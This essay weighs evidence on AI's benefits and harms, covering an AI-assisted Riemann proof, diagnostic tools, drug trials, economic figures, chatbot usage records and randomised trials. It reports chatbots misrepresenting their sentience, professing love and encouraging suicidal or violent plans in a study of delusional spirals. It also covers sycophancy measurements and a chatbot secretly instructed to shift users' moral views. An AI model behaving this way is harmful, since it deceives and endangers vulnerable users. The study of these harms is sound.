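AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the best-known problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI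 had released in September.

Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line Riemann proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept an invalid one.

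Nobody yet understands the proof in the ordinary sense. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

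These results strongly support the first part of Amodei's forecast, since he named the ability to prove unsolved theorems as one mark of powerful AI. They are much weaker evidence about medicine. Mathematical research doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients, and a computer can check the finished work in a day, so almost none of Amodei's five limits applies. The proofs may turn out to have practical uses, but they have not yet improved anyone's health.

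### Results in medicine

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible causes and settle on a diagnosis. They also weigh each test's cost against what it is likely to reveal.

Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. 박 (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that doctors scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. On cases from American emergency departments, the tool scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

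The comparison on the difficult cases somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the doctors were generalists working alone, while specialists or teams would usually handle such patients in a real hospital. The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, and the gap of 33 percentage points is still large. But a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor would otherwise have missed it and a treatment exists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to answer that.

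Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement comes from the underlying language models rather than from Microsoft's panel. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has also used GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so in this case the same model supports both a consumer chatbot and a promising medical tool. However, OpenAI could add an age check to ChatGPT without affecting the medical tool.

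Drug development is a better test of Amodei's forecast, because a new drug has to pass through the slow stages he hopes to shorten. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Ren and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to naming a candidate drug, which is fast for the industry.

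Xu and colleagues reported on a mid-stage trial of the drug in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups, and was designed mainly to test safety, so the benefit could be partly due to chance. Insilico had named the candidate in early 2021, so more than four years passed between the end of the AI-assisted design work and the publication of this small trial. Larger trials are still to come.

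At least one arguably AI-designed drug has gone further in trials. In December 2025 the drugmaker Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the last stage before a company applies for approval. Its discoverers relied heavily on simulations of molecular physics as well as machine learning, and people disagree about whether to call such a drug AI-designed. Neither drug came from a chatbot or needed superintelligence.

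### Effects on the economy

The economic figures are much smaller than the scientific results might suggest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of this is not yet a benefit of AI in the relevant sense, because GDP counts the construction of a data center whether or not anyone benefits from its use. Higher productivity, meaning more output from the same work and equipment, would be a better sign, but Furman calls the evidence for that "debatable and not large".

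In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. Some of the other 63% may also have saved money with AI but had to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices because their rivals use it too. GDP also leaves out most of the value that people get from free chatbots, and proving a theorem would barely change it. But if AI were already transforming the economy, we would expect to see larger measured effects than these.

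Forecasts of AI's economic benefits vary widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that it would raise world GDP by 7% over a similar period. An economy growing at Amodei's 10–20% a year would be 2.6 to 6.2 times its original size after a decade.

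The forecasts differ mainly because the forecasters disagree about what AI will do. Acemoglu multiplied the share of economic activity he expected AI to affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving, about 14%. His method works well for a tool that makes existing office tasks cheaper. It gives little weight to scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within the decade, and his inputs came from studies of 2023 chatbots. Amodei assumes that AI can do nearly all intellectual work, including research. The results in mathematics make Acemoglu's 4.6% look too low as an estimate of what AI can do, though perhaps not of what companies will use it for by 2034.

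### The forecasters' record

People have generally underestimated AI in recent years. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September.

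Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed that in July. Customers pay for AI because they expect to gain something from it, but revenue doesn't measure how much they gain, and it can grow quickly while most companies still see no effect on profit.

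In Todd's comparison, leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but much closer to the truth than the sceptics. This is a reason to take Amodei more seriously than most executives who promote their own product. But his medical forecast can't be checked as quickly. A company can run a mathematics test in hours and count its revenue every month, but nobody can find out in 18 months whether AI has doubled the human lifespan.

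Faster progress in AI also shortens only part of the time it takes to develop a cure. Suppose forecasters expect a sufficiently capable AI in four years, followed by one year of drug discovery and seven of testing and approval. If the AI arrives in one year instead, the cure comes after nine years rather than 12, so a 75% shorter wait for the AI shortens the wait for the cure by only 25%.

The same point applies to probabilities. To use invented numbers, someone might see a 50% chance of powerful AI within a decade, a 40% chance that it would then speed up medicine as much as Amodei says, and a 50% chance that the treatments would reach most of the people who need them. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. If the results of 2026 raise the first number to 90%, the total rises to 18%. Even if powerful AI became certain, the total could not exceed 20% unless evidence from trials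 and distribution changed the other two numbers. Nearly all of the spectacular recent evidence bears on the first number.

### Are the benefits still only promises?

Critics who dismiss the benefits as promises have a fairly strong case so far. The mathematics has not yet improved anyone's life, the diagnoses were of simulated patients, and AI has not visibly raised productivity. Amodei's essays are explicitly guesses, and he runs a company that profits if people believe them. The harms described in lawsuits, however, involve people who have already died.

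Part of this case has weakened since 2024, because the Riemann proof showed that language models can do original science, which many sceptics then doubted. Anyone who still says that AI will never cure a disease needs a reason specific to medicine. Good reasons exist, such as the length of trials, but they are reasons to expect the benefits late rather than never. The drug trials are also some evidence for the benefits, since patients have taken part and the early results are encouraging.

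The benefits would be very large even if Amodei exaggerates. He expects AI mostly to bring forward discoveries that people would have made anyway, so its value lies in the years saved. Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide. If AI brought effective treatment forward by only five years, a small fraction of the speedup he predicts, it could prevent up to 50 million of those deaths. To come near that figure, the treatment would have to reach almost every patient, including people in poor countries who now die of cancers that doctors elsewhere can already cure.

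## What usage records show about chatbot harms and benefits

The cures Amodei forecasts are years away at best, but hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, and developers keep records of what those people write. These records are mainly relevant to the first of the four questions, whether today's chatbots do more good than harm. Developers choose what to publish from the records, and outsiders can seldom check the results.

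### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The percentages are tiny, but ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
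|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Psychosis changes a person's beliefs and perceptions, often so much that they lose touch with reality. Mania brings grandiose ideas, extra energy and less need for sleep, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* explains. Some users show more than one of the three signs, so the rows' total of three million counts some people more than once.

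To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, and outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. A detection system then flagged conversations that matched. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they "may change materially" as its methods improve.

Rare events are hard to count this way because even a low error rate among other users can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose 160,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If the system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users, it would add about 400,000 false cases. The total would be 560,000, as in the table, but fewer than a third would be real. That total could also be too low. If the system raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true number would be 1.12 million.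 OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot correct the totals.

OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. They weren't judging whether users were in crisis, so this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the estimates in the table. OpenAI describes the agreement as fair. Two people who each approved four in five responses at random would agree 68% of the time.

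### How much the model improved

The estimates accompanied an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the rate of responses that didn't meet its standards fell by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in conversations that showed emotional reliance. OpenAI measured these changes itself, using its own definition of a good response.

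Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI reviewed more than 1,800 responses and judged that, depending on the topic, the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones than the older GPT-4o. These improvements are smaller than those OpenAI reported, but OpenAI compared the new model with the version of GPT-5 it had released in August, so the difference is not evidence that OpenAI exaggerated.

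A 65% fall could mean that the failure rate went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate for real conversations, so we cannot tell how many bad responses remained. The number could be large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At that volume, 0.05% is nine million messages a week with signs of suicidal thinking. If ChatGPT had answered a hypothetical 2% of them badly, the improvement would have cut bad answers from 180,000 a week to 63,000.

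OpenAI published results from more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's standards in 91% of them, up from 77%. OpenAI chose cases that were likely to produce bad responses, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

The update was the kind of safeguard described in the heart-drug example. OpenAI reduced the number of bad responses in about ten weeks without taking ChatGPT off the market, so at least some of the earlier ones could have been avoided while still offering a chatbot. A defender of early release could answer that OpenAI learned what to fix partly from real conversations. Neither OpenAI nor the clinicians measured what happened to users afterwards, so we know that the responses improved but can only infer that fewer people were harmed.

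### More recent figures

Other evidence points to progress. An August 2026 report found that chatbots were getting better at recognising suicide risk, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Anthropic studied personal guidance in a sample of conversations that about 639,000 people had with Claude in March and April 2026. It reported that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was half as common in relationship advice from Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reported on other Anthropic research, which estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. That estimate is a share of conversations rather than people, and it measures potential rather than actual distortion, so it can't be compared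 with OpenAI's 0.07%.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. On average, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average suggests that the typical teenager uses it lightly, but it could hide much heavier use by a few, who are probably at most risk of becoming dependent. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

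OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of those conversations might have ended by then anyway. To find out whether the reminder works, OpenAI would need to compare conversations that included it with similar ones that didn't.

An outside test published the same day was much less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, the parent received no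 alert.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished too soon. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. Geo News reported that Common Sense Media received notifications only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. A dozen test accounts cannot establish how often alerts fail across all families, but they can reveal a failure that would not be visible in OpenAI's averages.

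### What people use chatbots for

Chatterji and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, drew a random sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and used language models to classify one message from each. No person read the messages. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Users asked for tutoring or teaching in about one message in ten. In most writing requests, they wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

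Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and roleplay. Anthropic found that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. These results contradict a 2025 study by Marc Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from online forums and articles, where people are more likely to describe an intimate conversation with a chatbot than a request to shorten an email. The developers' samples are better evidence of how common each use is.

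A small share of messages can still involve many people. At 18 billion messages a week, 1.9% is about 340 million messages. In Pew Research Center's survey for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A teenager who asks for support once and for homework help 99 times counts towards that 12%, but only 1% of that teenager's messages are about emotions. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who said they were under 18, people who were not logged in and conversations that users had deleted. Someone might well delete a conversation about suicide, so the sample may miss some of the most serious conversations.

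OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that practical uses still dominated in 2026. Guidance, writing and information-seeking were the leading categories, although the share of messages about images and other media had grown to 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing tasks at work and that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages.

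OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* presents the 2025 findings as evidence that the chatbot creates economic value. The findings suggest that most people use it for ordinary, useful purposes. But we can't tell from a message's topic whether the reply was correct, whether a web search would have worked as well, or whether a student who asked for tutoring learned the material or avoided learning it.

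### What chatbots are worth to their users

Economists have tried to measure the benefit more directly by asking people how much money they would accept to go without chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults who use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or similar tools. The researchers offered each person one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. They estimated the average value of a month's access from the share of people who accepted each amount.

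In March 2026, generative AI gave the average user $124.50 a month in consumer surplus, the value users receive beyond what they pay. This was up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, it came to about $172 billion a year. By July 2026 the annual total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The number of users had grown since March, while the average value per user had fallen slightly.

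Most of this value goes to a minority of users. Half would have given up their chatbots for a month in return for $11.40 or less, while 12% refused even $500. The calculation values chatbots at $500 for those who refused, so they account for at least $60 (0.12 × $500) of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. Their true valuations could be much higher, which would make the total an underestimate.

The estimate may also be too high. The offers were hypothetical, and people may refuse an imaginary $50 that they would accept in cash. More seriously, a person who has become dependent on a chatbot would also demand a lot of money to give it up. That demand raises the estimated benefit, even if the person would be better off without the chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not accounted for "digital addiction", loss of expertise or effects on other people.

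The estimate still helps show how large the harms would have to be to cancel the benefits. US government agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, a benefit of $183 billion a year equals the value of preventing about 14,000 deaths. The US has around 49,000 suicides a year, so chatbots would have to be raising that number by more than a quarter for the extra deaths alone to outweigh what users say they gain. An increase that large would be easy to see in national statistics.

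This comparison makes it more plausible that chatbots do more good than harm in the United States, though it leaves out nonfatal harms, which may make up most of the total. It isn't an argument against safeguards, because a safeguard that prevented 100 deaths a year would be worth $1.3 billion by the same standard. It would be worth adopting unless it reduced the value users get from chatbots by more than 0.7%.

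### Why the records do not show cause

People had suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 1.4% had made a plan. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have millions who have recently considered suicide.

OpenAI's 0.15% covers a week and the 1.4% covers a year, so the two can't be compared directly. If every period of suicidal planning lasted less than a week and the periods were spread evenly over the year, about 0.03% of adults would be making plans in any given week. If every period lasted all year, the weekly figure would be 1.4%. It would be 0.15% if the periods lasted five or six weeks on average and everyone told ChatGPT about them every week. But many people surely tell it nothing, and its users live all over the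 world, so they could be less troubled than the general public, equally troubled or more troubled.

Even if users were clearly more troubled, that would not show that ChatGPT had harmed them, because people in distress may seek out a listener that is free and available at any hour. Signs of improvement are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found that people's messages became more positive during conversations where they sought advice, counselling or companionship. But people often look for help when they feel worst, and would feel somewhat better later anyway. Users might also sound happier while a chatbot is encouraging their delusions.

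Chat logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them show in more detail how harm might occur. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined logs that such people had submitted. In every participant's logs, the chatbot professed romantic love or strong friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such statements were about twice as long as those without them. Perhaps the statements kept people talking, but they also have more chances to appear in a longer conversation. The study also found many cases in which a chatbot encouraged or helped with suicidal or violent plans. Because everyone in the sample had reported harm, the study cannot show how common such conversations are, or how many people in similar distress a chatbot has helped.

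The uncertainty is greatest for deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly nine in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of every 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. If using it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Lawsuits can reveal some of the additional deaths, but not the deaths that a chatbot prevented.

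OpenAI's usage records look much the same in both cases. When someone stops writing to ChatGPT, the company usually can't tell whether that person has recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Linking accounts to death records would help, but researchers would still need to know how many deaths to expect without ChatGPT. If they knew that number exactly, they could detect a change of 720 deaths a year, because random variation in a total of 72,000 is only about 270. But raising the assumed suicide rate from 9.0 to 9.1 per 100,000 adds 800 expected deaths, more than the effect they are looking for. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health, so nobody knows their underlying rate that precisely.

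A randomised trial would avoid this problem by comparing people who were given a chatbot with similar people who were not. But to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a 1% change in the suicide rate, researchers would need to follow about 1.7 billion people in each group for a year. Trials of chatbots therefore measure more common outcomes, such as loneliness.

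## What experiments on chatbot users have found

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses a chatbot or which version they use, so a clear difference between the groups at the end is good evidence that the chatbot caused it. Researchers often express this difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily vary. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of 0.4 SD to about the 66th.

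### Loneliness and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large trials, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

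The differences between these groups were tiny. People who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics ended it lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were all 0.04 or less on a scale from 1 to 4. These results are not purely randomised, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people talked, and the voice groups talked for longer than the text group.

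The trial is better known for finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so we can't conclude from this that heavy use made them lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so we can also learn little from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

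Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there were no non-users to compare them with, and the time of year could explain both changes.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when existing users stop using AI assistants. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and a browser extension blocked AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The researchers found no clear effect on mood, general wellbeing or time spent working.

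Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so artificial friendship is unlikely to explain the result. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots replace many small requests for help, so people lose some human contact.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and the 14-day group earned $80 for complying while the one-day group earned $5.71. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were its least lonely members, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for differences they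 had measured.

This trial also included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 12% of users refused to give up chatbots for a month even for $500. Such people, who may include the most dependent users, would not have joined this trial. Among those who did join, people who had had an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used AI for longer each day did not. This gives some reason to doubt that daily hours of use caused the loneliness in the earlier trial.

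Companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, might have stronger effects, but a small trial found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion. With only about 90 people in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.1 SD.

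### Therapy

Researchers have found larger benefits from chatbots built to treat mental illness. A team at Dartmouth College tested its own chatbot, Therabot, on people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that users diagnosed with depression had an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms.

That figure compares the same people before and after treatment, and many depressed people improve without treatment. In the trial, Heinz and colleagues gave 106 people access to Therabot for four weeks and put 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, so about two-fifths of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The remaining difference, about 0.85 standard deviations, is still large.

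The trial does not establish that Therabot works as well as a human therapist, because it compared Therabot with a waiting list. That comparison is easy to beat, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help. The results also do not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had trained Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations so that they could step in if someone was in danger. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they warned that nobody trains or evaluates existing companion chatbots to treat symptoms as severe as those in the trial.

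Other therapy chatbots have done less well. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined trials of chatbots designed to help people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In ten studies with 1,301 participants, depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups. In eight studies with 1,161 participants, the effect on anxiety was 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on mental health as limited because most studies are small and short.

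### Tutoring

Three trials of AI tutoring published in 2026 gave very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI) describes a trial in secondary schools in Sierra Leone. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) studied struggling maths students in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland.

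| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classes | Students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| AI tool | Google's Gemini, in half of maths lessons | Khan Academy exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | Optional assistant on the course website |
| Comparison | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
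| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Typical student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in maths tests | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in maths tests | −0.37 SD in final grades within the same course; −0.29 SD across all courses |

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini and then led a class discussion. Gemini's messages were mostly guiding questions, and only about 2% gave a solution outright. An outside organisation wrote the tests, which reduces the concern that Google was evaluating its own product. But the comparison classes continued with ordinary lessons, so working in pairs on new devices may account for some of the gain. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

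Stronger students gained more, with the benefit rising by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each additional SD in starting score. A student who started one SD above average could expect to gain about 0.45 SD, compared with only about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below average.

Students in Tennessee rarely asked the AI tutor for help. They typically sent it a message in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy's exercises produce similar gains without AI. Their trial tested the exercises and the tutor together, so it did not measure the effect of either one alone. The package is good value at about $15 per student per year, but the AI may have contributed little to that value.

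The Maryland result is the most alarming of the three and the hardest to believe. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) points out that an assistant 85% of students never opened should not have had such a large effect. If it harmed only the students who used it, a loss of 0.29 SD across all students would mean a loss of about 0.29/0.15 = 1.9 SD per user. That would move an average student into the bottom 3%, yet about 40% of users opened the assistant only once.

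Offering the assistant might have hurt students in some other way, for instance if they took it as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. The result could also be due to chance. Liu randomly chose 15 of the 30 instructors, so a few strict markers in one group could have shifted the average, and the estimate across all courses was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, and better evidence that students may ignore a tutor that isn't part of their lessons.

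The university's provost did at least have Liu study the assistant before making it available to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026).

A larger trial supports the idea that teachers make the difference. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, and randomly chose which classes would use them immediately and which a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors created practice exams, role-playing exercises and coaches that asked questions instead of supplying answers. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 SD when each class counted equally and by 0.32 SD when each student did.

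The interval around the first estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true effect could be very small. Instructors who spend weeks designing a tool may also improve their teaching in other ways, and the trial cannot separate this from the effect of the AI. The contrast with Maryland is still informative, because instructors there could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two were using it at the end of the term.

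The quality of the AI is probably not the main obstacle. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains. Those students received tutoring as part of the study, whereas the students in Tennessee and Maryland mostly had to seek it out.

### Moral judgements

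Chatbots can also change what people believe. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

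When someone had rated an act above five, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and the average of these ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0. When the rating was below five, it argued for a stricter view, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. The changes lasted, with averages of 6.8 and 4.7 about two weeks later. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed.

In this design the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them. The comparison cases started near the middle on average, so they are a poor guide to how much drift to expect. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but randomizing the direction of persuasion would have been more convincing. The upward shift also comes from only 26 people.

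Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues conclude that they did not notice the manipulation. This is indirect evidence, since a person can notice that someone is arguing for a view without finding them especially convincing. The trial also had no human persuader, so it cannot show that a chatbot is better at persuading people than a friend with the same arguments.

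Persuasion by a chatbot can be beneficial. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. In both experiments the researchers told the chatbot what to argue for, so the results are evidence that a developer could change its users' beliefs, for better or worse. They don't measure how often ordinary conversations change people's values.

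### Harms too rare for a trial

None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. To compare how often an event happens in two equal groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the event in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At the worldwide suicide rate of nine per 100,000 a year, p₁ is 0.00009. If chatbots doubled the risk, p₂ would be 0.00018, and the calculation becomes

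n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00027 / 0.00009² ≈ 261,000

Researchers would therefore have to follow about 260,000 people in each group for a year, and would expect about 23 deaths in one group and 47 in the other. In a trial like Zhao and colleagues', of 625 people over two weeks, they would expect about 0.002 suicides at the ordinary rate.

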